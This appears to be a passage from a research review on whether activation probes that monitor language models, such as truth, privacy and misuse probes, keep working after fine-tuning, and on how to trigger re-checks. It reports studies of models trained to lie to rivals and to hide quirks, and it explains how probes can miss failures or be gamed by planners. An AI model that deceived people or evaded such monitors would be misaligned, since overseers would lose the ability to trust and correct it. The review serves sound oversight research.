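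Comparisons between the stages of post-training fit this pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a model is being tested. In OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, the direction turned about 44 degrees (a cosine of 0.72) between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. It hardly moved after that, and the directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage were within 4 degrees of each other. In the earlier example, with class centres 3 units apart, a turn of 44 degrees would lower a frozen probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.94.

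Developers know when these changes of data or objective will happen, so they don't need a detector to find them. A detector might still help distinguish fine-tunes that harm the monitor from those that don't, but the overall size of the internal change is a poor guide. Shire and Kim measured how far the average activation of harmless prompts moved, in standardized units. It moved 29 units after 25 steps on general instructions and 22 units after 100 steps on the safety examples. Yet the monitor's false-alarm rate was off by a typical factor of 4.6 after the safety examples, compared with 1.6 after the general instructions.

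The direction of the shifts explains the difference. Both were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.035. Multiplying each cosine by the length of its shift gives the movement along the probe's direction, which was about −0.04 units for general instructions and 0.8 for the safety examples. A general detector would respond to the whole shift, almost all of which has no effect on the probe. The part that does affect the probe is the change in its average score, which researchers can calculate at any step from a few hundred unlabelled prompts.

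## Truth probes before and after post-training

Duan's benchmark leaves open whether truth probes go stale as often as probes for personal information do. Other researchers have tested truth probes on models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained base model into an assistant. The probes mostly kept ranking true statements above false ones, with some clear exceptions. Their scores could also shift even when the truth direction hardly changed.

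### From base models to chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the finished Instruct model and with a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Each prompt showed four statements with the correct verdicts and then a fifth without one. They read the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", then fitted difference-of-means probes on five sets of statements and tested the probes on a sixth.

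The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of each post-trained model's own probe and of the frozen probe from the base model.

| Test statements | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
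| Chemical symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The frozen probe did better than the new one in eight of the twelve comparisons and was at most 2.3 percentage points worse in the others. Du and colleagues report the same pattern for Mistral-7B. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, so a large shift in all the scores should have lowered accuracy, unless Du and colleagues centred each model's activations first.

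The base model's direction also kept its causal effect. Adding it to a post-trained model's activations could reverse the model's answer about whether a statement was true. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the opposite answer, its effect differed by at most 0.04 from that of the post-trained model's own direction.

The same post-training replaced the direction that controls refusals. The Instruct model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut the rate to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95 per cent.

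### Training a model to play a character

A model that role-plays Darwin will assert things that are now known to be false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether training a model to role-play changes its truth direction. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each of 30 historical, fictional and contemporary characters, then fitted a new truth probe to each copy. At layer 30, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original, which means they had rotated by only about 14 degrees.

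The frozen probe's average score over 14,400 statements fell from −0.89 to −1.24. A statement that had scored 0.2 and fell by the average amount would now score −0.15 and count as false. Applying the refitted probes to the unchanged model lowered the average even more, to −1.32, so a small change in a probe can change its scores a lot.

The size of these shifts may differ at other layers. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes on plain text. On true and false statements in chat format, the original probe did no better than chance at layer 30 but had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56.

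The results for the direction are also less reassuring at layer 56. The average cosine there for the historical characters was 0.82 (35 degrees), but only 0.40 (66 degrees) after Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the model's own self-descriptions in that role.

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice also behaves badly on unrelated questions, turned the truth direction substantially too. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Qwen2.5-14B. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast these figures with 0.97 for role-play, which they measured at a different layer. At the layer where Llama gave 0.58, role-play gave 0.82, so emergent misalignment still turned the direction more, but by a smaller margin than the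 0.97 suggests.

### Training on documents about an invented company

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested frozen truth probes after training meant to change what a model believes. To create models with a hidden quirk, such as protecting animals at the user's expense, they fine-tuned a chat model on about 40,000 synthetic documents for each of four quirks. The documents described the quirk as a trait of an invented AI system from an invented company.

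They also tried what they call grafting, in which they train the same kind of update on the base model and then add it to the chat model's weights. The table gives the frozen probe's average AUC over the four quirks. The second test for each model measures whether the probe scores real people, places and companies as more real than fictional or made-up ones.

| Model and test | Before | Trained directly | Grafted |
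|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, factual statements | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B, real or invented | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual statements | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real or invented | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Truth probes can therefore also work less well after post-training. By Duan's standard of a 0.05 fall in AUC, three of the four directly trained Qwen models and one of the four Llama models had a big drop on factual statements. The true losses may be larger, because the factual test was probably easy and seems to have reused statements from the fitting set. On plain text, the original models' probes had a perfect AUC on this test, compared with about 0.95 and 0.97 on topics left out of the fitting.

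The damage was not always permanent. Nutter and colleagues trained the models a second time, on conversations that taught them to hide the quirk. In the directly trained Qwen models, the frozen probe's AUC for distinguishing real things from invented ones rose to 0.91 with ordinary supervised training, higher than before any fine-tuning. It reached only 0.75 with a method that also penalized bad examples.

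It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to the probe becoming stale. The directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, compared with 1 per cent for the original model. If a model's internal representation of fiction has changed in the same way, a faithful probe should score Harry Potter as more real. Because re-validation labels record what is true in the world, not what the model represents, a working probe can look broken when the model has acquired false beliefs. If a newly fitted probe still separated real from invented things, that would be evidence that the old probe had become stale.

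### Ranking and the cut-off

A probe can lose accuracy because it ranks statements less well or because its cut-off is in the wrong place. In the earlier example, the averages for true and false statements are 3 units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at zero, true statements average 1.5 and false ones −1.5.

| Change | AUC | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
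|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 7% | 7% |
| Every score falls by 1.5 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.1% |
| The direction turns by 60° | 0.86 | 23% | 23% |

If half the statements are true, the two kinds of damage reduce accuracy by similar amounts, from 93 per cent to 75 and 77 per cent. Moving the cut-off fully repairs the first kind, but the second needs a new direction or a realignment. The first kind does not change AUC, so it would not show up in the figures from Nutter and colleagues.

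Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much further Open Character Training moved a character's false beliefs toward the average true statement than it moved other falsehoods on the same topics. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Llama, the difference was only 0.04 with the original direction and scale. When they kept the direction but set the 0 and the 1 from the new model's activations, the difference rose to 0.39. The old direction still detected the change once they reset its scale, even though the best-fitting direction had turned by 66 degrees.

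Probe scores can shift without any training. A prompt telling Llama to speak as a historical figure produced a gap of 0.86 in raw probe score at layer 56 between falsehoods the figure would have believed and falsehoods the figure would have rejected. The prompt and fine-tuning together produced a gap of 0.93. An alarm that monitors training would miss the prompt's effect because prompting does not change the weights.

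### Other properties, and where the probe reads

Reinforcement learning can greatly change the direction that represents a property in a model without making the property harder to detect. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a public version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. The probes tested whether a prompt called for reasoning or for recalling a fact, rather than testing for truth. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, yet newly fitted probes still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

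The result is weak evidence about truth probes. A classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.99 on the same 400 prompts, so the probes may have detected vocabulary. The public version's name also suggests that it was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that supplied some of the reasoning prompts.

A low cosine also doesn't prove that the old probe would fail. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first activation and one that reads only the second are perpendicular, but both have an AUC of 1. Testing the frozen probe directly avoids this problem.

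The token position at which a probe is applied may matter as well. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. If a question follows a statement, it cannot affect the activations at the statement, but the activations at the end of the prompt combine the statement with the question. Post-training that changes how a model answers could therefore alter the activations at the end of the prompt while leaving those at the statement mostly unchanged.

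*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this pattern by copying activations between versions of a model at chosen tokens. The paper is mainly about whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. In two model families, post-training changed the answers. From the middle layers onward, copying the activations at tokens after the text transferred this change from one version to the other, but copying the activations at the text's own tokens did not. In a separate experiment, training on about 2,000 labelled authorship judgements changed the answers but had little effect on probes of the text's activations.

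Laubrock also tested truth with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Newly fitted probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. By the middle layers, the correction was in the activations after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined.

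These results suggest that a truth probe is more likely to keep working after post-training if it reads the end of the statement rather than the point where the answer forms. The Llama results don't support that, because Du and colleagues read the activations at the answer and still found almost no loss in probe performance. Their four solved examples may have helped the base model use what it represented, leaving less for post-training to correct. Laubrock fitted truth probes only at the last token of the prompt, so that experiment doesn't compare truth probes at the two positions.

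### Why a stable direction does not prove faithfulness

A high cosine similarity between an old and a new probe means that the same fitting procedure, given the same statements, found nearly the same feature in both models. If those statements let the first probe detect plausible text instead of truth, the second could have the same flaw.

Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that their probe does not classify claims as true merely because educated people once accepted them. It gave an average score of −1.10 to outdated beliefs, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and −0.97 to claims that people of the time already knew were false. Statements that were true both then and now averaged 0.41. The direction that separated the two kinds of falsehood was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

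But educated people today know that the aether does not exist, so a reporter that outputs what informed people now believe would give the same scores as a faithful one. Finding a stable direction does not rule out this substitution.

The scores are somewhat related to the models' behaviour. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the role-playing models on their characters' false beliefs, the models defended 7 per cent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so most of the variation in which claims the models defended remained unexplained.

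A frozen probe may also miss knowledge that the model represents in a new way after post-training. Du and colleagues ran the model on a false statement and replaced some of its activations with those from a matching true one, to see whether the verdict changed. Activations from the base model nearly always changed the post-trained model's verdict, but activations from the post-trained model often failed to change the base model's. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. This resembles the Game of Life example, where a reporter for the cell-based method has no way to translate gliders. A probe could pass every test on old facts and still fail on facts that the model represents only in the new form.

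### Why privacy probes broke more often

Duan found big drops in 57 per cent of cases for the personal-information monitor, far more than the results for base and chat models would lead us to expect for truth probes. Differences in how hard the tests are may explain part of this gap. The table shows the effect of the same 60-degree turn on groups that are different distances apart, with the noise still at 1.

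| Distance between the groups | AUC before | AUC after a 60° turn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The last row is close to what happened to Duan's personal-information monitor before realignment. The same rotation could reduce a truth probe's AUC by only 0.02 if the probe were tested on very easy statements. So a smaller AUC loss for the truth probe doesn't by itself show that the truth direction is more stable.

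But easy statements cannot explain all of the stability that Du and colleagues found. On general facts, the Instruct model's own probe was right only 82 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a 60-degree turn would have reduced accuracy to about 68 per cent, but the base model's probe scored 81 per cent.

The size of the update does not explain well whether a truth probe keeps working. The SFT model in that experiment was trained on Tülu 3, which has more than 900,000 conversations in the version that Laubrock searched, and the probe still worked. Sturgeon and colleagues rotated Llama's truth direction by about 55 degrees with only about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. In the experiments by Nutter and colleagues, quadrupling the rank of the LoRA update, which lets it change the weights in more directions, lowered the frozen probe's AUC for one quirk from 0.84 to only 0.81.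 Putting the same tag at the start of every document, which lets a model associate the content with the tag, had a larger effect. With the tag, the average AUC for Qwen on factual statements stayed at 0.97 instead of falling to 0.90.

The position a probe reads from does not distinguish the stable cases from the fragile ones either. In Du's experiment, truth probes worked well when reading from the answer, and the probes that lost accuracy in the Qwen models read from the end of the statement.

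What the training is meant to change better explains which probes survive. Truth helps a model predict many kinds of text, and little in ordinary post-training should change how the model represents it. Post-training deliberately changes refusal, and the refusal direction changed in the same Llama models whose truth direction survived. Some of Duan's fine-tunes likewise taught models to handle personal information differently. Training on documents that treat an invented company as real did the most damage to the distinction between real and invented things, at least in Qwen. Duan's monitor for unsafe requests is an exception, because it mostly survived training on refusals.

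How widely a probe generalizes may also affect whether it still works after fine-tuning. Du's truth probes worked on topics they had not been fitted on, but Laubrock's authorship probes, fitted on newspaper articles, typically did slightly worse than chance at ranking chat messages, with an AUC of about 0.37. A narrow probe like this relies on cues specific to one kind of text, and fine-tuning may be more likely to disturb them.

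To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could fit a truth probe and a privacy probe on the same model, at the same layer and token, and choose test sets on which both start with the same AUC. They could then fine-tune one copy of the model on handling personal information and another on false documents. If the purpose of the training is the right explanation, each fine-tuning run should lower the AUC more for the probe whose property it targets.

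## What a trigger adds to scheduled checks, and what a check can certify

In a long training run, a trigger is worth using only if it finds most of a truth probe's failures with fewer checks than a fixed schedule would need. The checks must also be able to detect a failed probe, which is difficult.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a probe has failed at a checkpoint, the trigger either starts a check, which is a hit, or doesn't, which is a miss. A false alarm is a check started while the probe still works. Sensitivity is the share of failures for which the trigger starts a check, and detection delay is the number of checkpoints between a failure and the check that finds it.

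In a hypothetical run with 1,000 checkpoints, a probe fails at 10 of them. A trigger with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false alarm rate would catch 8 of these failures, miss 2, and raise about 50 false alarms at the other 990 checkpoints. It would therefore prompt about 58 checks, of which 8 would be useful.

How a trigger compares with a schedule depends on how long failures last. In the table, a brief failure affects one checkpoint, as when OLMo3-32B's arithmetic score collapsed. A lasting failure continues until a check finds it and someone replaces the probe.

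| Policy | Checks | Brief failures found, out of 10 | Average delay for lasting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every checkpoint | 1,000 | 10 | 0 checkpoints |
| Check every 10th | 100 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Check every 17th | 59 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Trigger | 58 | 8 | 4 |

The trigger is far better at finding brief failures, since a schedule would need about 800 checks to find 8 of them. Its advantage is smaller when failures last. It finds 8 lasting failures immediately, and checks prompted by false alarms eventually find the other 2, after 20 checkpoints on average. Checking every tenth checkpoint gives nearly the same average delay over all 10 failures and guarantees that none lasts more than 9 checkpoints undetected. The trigger alone sets no limit on the delay, but adding a scheduled check at every fiftieth checkpoint would cap it at 49 checkpoints and raise the total to about 77 checks.

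When failures are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. When Shire and Kim tested their check on stored harmless prompts, about two-thirds of the cases were damaged, so most of its alarms were correct. The check caught 92 per cent of the damaged cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the undamaged ones. In the invented run, where 1 per cent of checkpoints have a failure, the same rates would give 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Shire and Kim also tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which reacts to any change in the distribution of the probe's scores. It caught more of the damaged cases but wrongly flagged 46 per cent of the undamaged ones, which would mean about 450 false alarms in the invented run.

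### CUSUM and the price of a short delay

A trigger has to turn a noisy signal into a decision. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a threshold, but it ignores earlier readings, so it is poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard rule that adds up the evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of such methods, give it as

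W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W_0 = 0

Here x_n is the latest reading, and ℓ(x_n) is the logarithm of the ratio of that reading's probability after the change to its probability before. Before the change, ℓ is negative on average, so W stays near zero. After the change, ℓ is positive on average, so W climbs until it reaches the threshold and sets off the alarm.

Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and the change raises their mean from 0 to 1. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. The readings 0.2, −0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.2 give W the values 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.8 and 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at the sixth reading, although no single reading reached 2.

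A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a mean that rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

There is a limit on how good this trade-off can be. If the rule may raise one false alarm per M readings on average, the best achievable average delay is about

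log M / D

where D is the average of ℓ after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normal readings, D = δ²/2. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are rare. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, it gives a delay of about 14 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and about 1,400 for a tenth of one. If each reading comes from a checkpoint and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, even the shorter delay is 14,000 steps.

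For the trigger in the invented example to catch 80 per cent of failures from a single reading, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a failure has to move the signal by about 2.5 standard deviations. Slow drift would not move it that far between neighbouring checkpoints.

The basic theory also assumes independent readings whose distribution is stable until the change. Most training signals have a trend. For example, the loss falls and the estimated LLC mostly rises, so CUSUM on the raw values would react to the trend. Users have to subtract the expected trend first, which requires knowing how the signal behaves in a run without a failure.

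Live triggers exist for simpler problems. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a language model, describes a system that compares the most recent losses at every step with two thresholds, one for sustained high loss and one for spike height. When the system confirms a lasting divergence, it restarts training from the last stable checkpoint. Loss spikes are simpler to handle because they are large and have a standard remedy, whereas a probe can fail while the loss looks normal.

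### Detecting a change and dating it afterwards

CUSUM as described above is an online method because it uses only the readings so far. Offline methods locate changes after the whole series has been collected. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) divides the field into these two groups. An offline method can help researchers study a finished run, but it cannot trigger a check during the run.

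The name CUSUM is used both for methods that date changes and for alarms, which can cause confusion. For each checkpoint, the CUSUM rule in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* subtracts the average of a grammar measure before the checkpoint from the average after it, then picks the checkpoint with the largest difference. The average after a checkpoint depends on the rest of the run, so this rule dates changes and cannot serve as an alarm.

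Even the dates are uncertain. The study compared this CUSUM rule with another offline method, which looks for changes in the whole distribution. For nine sentence types that the model learned late, the average date was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with the other method. One possible reason is that this version of CUSUM weights short and long segments equally, so a few noisy checkpoints near either end of the run can produce the largest difference.

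This affects how triggers are scored, because an alarm at step 7,500 would be about 500 steps late by one of those average dates and nearly 13,000 steps early by the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring alarms against a frozen probe's accuracy, provided they decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy counts as a failure.

### A test of label-free alarms on image encoders

The closest work to the missing experiment used image models. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted new linear readouts to measure how well the factors could be read from the encoder's features. In many runs this readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak.

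Kakati then applied CUSUM and two similar rules to the training loss and other statistics that need no labels. The thresholds came from control runs that did not decline. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline. An epoch was 500 training steps, and the relevant checkpoints were ten epochs apart.

The best pairings of signal and rule gave a timely alarm in 9 of 26 declines. Depending on the signal, they also raised alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs without a decline. Kakati picked these pairings after seeing the results of more than 150 combinations, so 9 is probably optimistic. By a rough calculation, one alarm at a random checkpoint in each run would have been timely in 3 to 6 of the declines.

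Most of the signals did not reveal the decline because they kept improving during it. While one combination of the three factors became much harder to read, the loss kept falling and the features spread more evenly over the available directions, which users of these statistics normally take as a good sign.

Another signal, which Kakati had computed by mistake, worked far better. With one way of setting the thresholds, CUSUM applied to it caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm among the 13 other runs. The signal was computed from groups of images that shared one factor and differed in the other two, so building the groups requires knowing the factors. The equivalent for truth would be groups of statements that share a truth value and differ in everything else, and building those requires truth labels.

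These results are discouraging for a label-free trigger, but they come from tests of only three alarm rules on small image encoders. Kakati also refitted the readouts at each checkpoint, so the declines resemble erasure more than drift. A frozen probe might have failed at other times.

In the invented example, the trigger would lose its advantage for lasting failures if its sensitivity were 9 in 26, or 35 per cent. The average delay would rise to about 13 checkpoints, compared with 9 for a schedule with the same number of checks. The trigger breaks even at a sensitivity of a little under 60 per cent. Below that, too many failures are found only when a false alarm prompts a check, and false alarms are less evenly spaced than scheduled checks.

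### When a trigger saves work

The comparison so far has counted checks, but a check can take very little computation. A thousand stored statements of 20 tokens each make 20,000 tokens. One training step of a Pythia model processes 2 million tokens, and because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, the step takes about as much computation as running the model on 6 million tokens. The check therefore takes about a three-hundredth of the computation of one training step, far less than an LLC estimate. Developers with a stored test set can run it at every checkpoint and find all ten failures without a detector.

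A trigger is useful when each check needs new work from people. Stored statements can leak into the training data, and some facts change, so a check may need new statements. For a probe of medical or legal claims, specialists may have to label them. If each new test took a specialist one day, testing all 1,000 checkpoints would take 1,000 days, while testing only when the trigger fires would take 58.

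Developers could also combine the two approaches by running the less demanding test at every checkpoint and using the trigger only to decide when to run more demanding tests, which look for failures the first test cannot detect.

### What passing a check proves

If a probe classifies 500 randomly chosen statements without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on statements of that kind is below about 0.6 per cent. A probe with a 0.6 per cent error rate would get all 500 right only about one time in 20 (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to the kind of statement sampled. Claims that nobody can label cannot be in the sample, so the result sets no limit on the probe's error rate for them.

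Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such a check cannot separate. The direct translator converts the model's internal variables into human concepts and answers from those. The human simulator answers what a person would conclude from watching the video that the model predicts. Both are right whenever people are right, but the human simulator matches the labels better when people are wrong. If 5 of the 500 labels repeat a common misconception and the model represents the correct answers, the human simulator scores 100 per cent and the direct translator 99.

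Better labels can expose some bad reporters but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, stage tampering that would fool other people, and label the results. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would go wrong only on tampering that relies on something no person understands, which no human operator could stage. The researchers find a similar counterexample when AI assistants help people understand more.

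They reject an approach once they find any plausible case in which it fails, because they argue that a technique that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They accept that extra cameras in the vault are worth having, but are not satisfied with relying on them. The same objection applies to a trigger followed by a labelled check.

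One reply is that an imperfect alarm still helps. If nine of ten probe failures are ordinary drift, finding those nine early prevents errors even if the alarm misses the tenth. Whether that is enough depends on what people use the probe for and, above all, on whether anything selects for the failures that the check misses.

Unlike ordinary drift, a planner can select for a probe's errors. Suppose a reporter wrongly declares the diamond safe for 1 plan in 1,000. A plan picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these, but a planner that searches 10,000 plans will have about ten of them available, and it will choose one if its predicted video looks best. The alarm is therefore useful for maintaining a probe that researchers use to study a model, but it is weak protection for a system that searches for plans the probe approves.

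### Truth probes that follow something else

The human simulator is hypothetical, but recent experiments have found probes with a similar ambiguity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit and told them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the required answer add up to 1.

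One Gemma-2-9B model, trained with reinforcement learning to play this game, lied in every conversation with a rival. At its last layer, truth probes fitted on ally conversations averaged an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations across three training runs. These probes tracked either the required answer or the model's own answer, which were always identical. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1 on the same activations. A researcher with only the ally-fitted probes might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

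The same ambiguity affects the comparison between frozen and newly fitted probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one version, a frozen probe fitted on other instructions and a newly fitted probe both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. With rivals, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the new one 0.080. Re-validation on ally conversations would have passed both, and replacing the frozen probe with the new one would have made performance with rivals much worse.

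Freezing a probe is sometimes less safe than refitting it. When a Gemma model had to infer the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, the AUC of frozen probes fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted ones reached 1. In the main experiments the prompt stated the bit, so the successful probes may only have read a copy of it. The remedy, fitting on both kinds of conversation, also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which people may not have when they most need the probe.

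*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the correctness of an answer from the model's own judgement of it. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, and Lu then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Correctness and judgement differed when a model endorsed a wrong answer, such as 14 × 14 = 197, or rejected a correct one. Lu fitted difference-of-means probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUCs for that reversed order between 0.567 and 0.874.

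Lu selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the result does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The probes also may not have failed. If the model believes that 14 × 14 is 197, a probe that tracks belief should classify that answer as true. The probes might instead detect commitment to an answer already given, and Lu notes that the experiment cannot separate these explanations. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a frozen probe's output moved with the answer that the model kept, which would fit commitment. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

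Besides misconceptions and negated statements, re-validation sets can include correct answers that the model rejects and true statements that it has instructions to deny. Each addition rules out only one confusion, so the sets can't rule out confusions that nobody has thought of.

### Checks without labels

A check that needed no labels could in principle cover claims that people cannot judge. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published by Anthropic, tested methods that find a truth-like signal without labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions to judge hard ones.

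Contrast-consistent search, one of the label-free methods, takes each claim followed by "yes" and again followed by "no", and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite and confident scores. Truth has this property, but so do other features. Someone's politics, for example, can also lead to opposite answers. On a collection of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly asked about accuracy.

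The label-free methods were also poor at separating safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, even when the training set had equal numbers of each, and they often got worse when nearly all of it was safe. Many methods were as confident about political value judgements, which have no factual answer, as about maths solutions. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples to a label-free method, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden until they are catastrophic, because people need these methods most where they have no labels to test them with.

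Realignment needs no labels either, but it carries over whatever the old probe detected. If realignment transferred both of Jayabahu's Llama probes perfectly to a new version of the model, both would still pass the check on ally conversations, but one would still have an AUC of 0.986 with rivals and the other 0.080.

### What laboratories do with deployed probes

Some laboratories already use activation probes to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues state, according to Shire and Kim, that their findings informed the deployment of such probes in publicly used versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that work alongside separate classifier models to detect harmful exchanges, with very little extra computation. We cannot tell from a probe's deployment alone whether the laboratory refits or re-validates it for each version of the model.

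Researchers who have tested probes across updates give similar advice. Duan describes staleness as invisible without new measurements, and suggests trying label-free repair first and retraining with labels only if the monitor is still stale. Das and Fioretto, whose work Shire and Kim discuss, advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates. Another study that Shire and Kim describe, on OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B, recommends re-validating a probe at its actual cut-off after every update. In that study, updates to an already post-trained model moved the cut-off less than updates to the base model did. If that holds for truth probes, the check after the first stage of post-training is the most important one.
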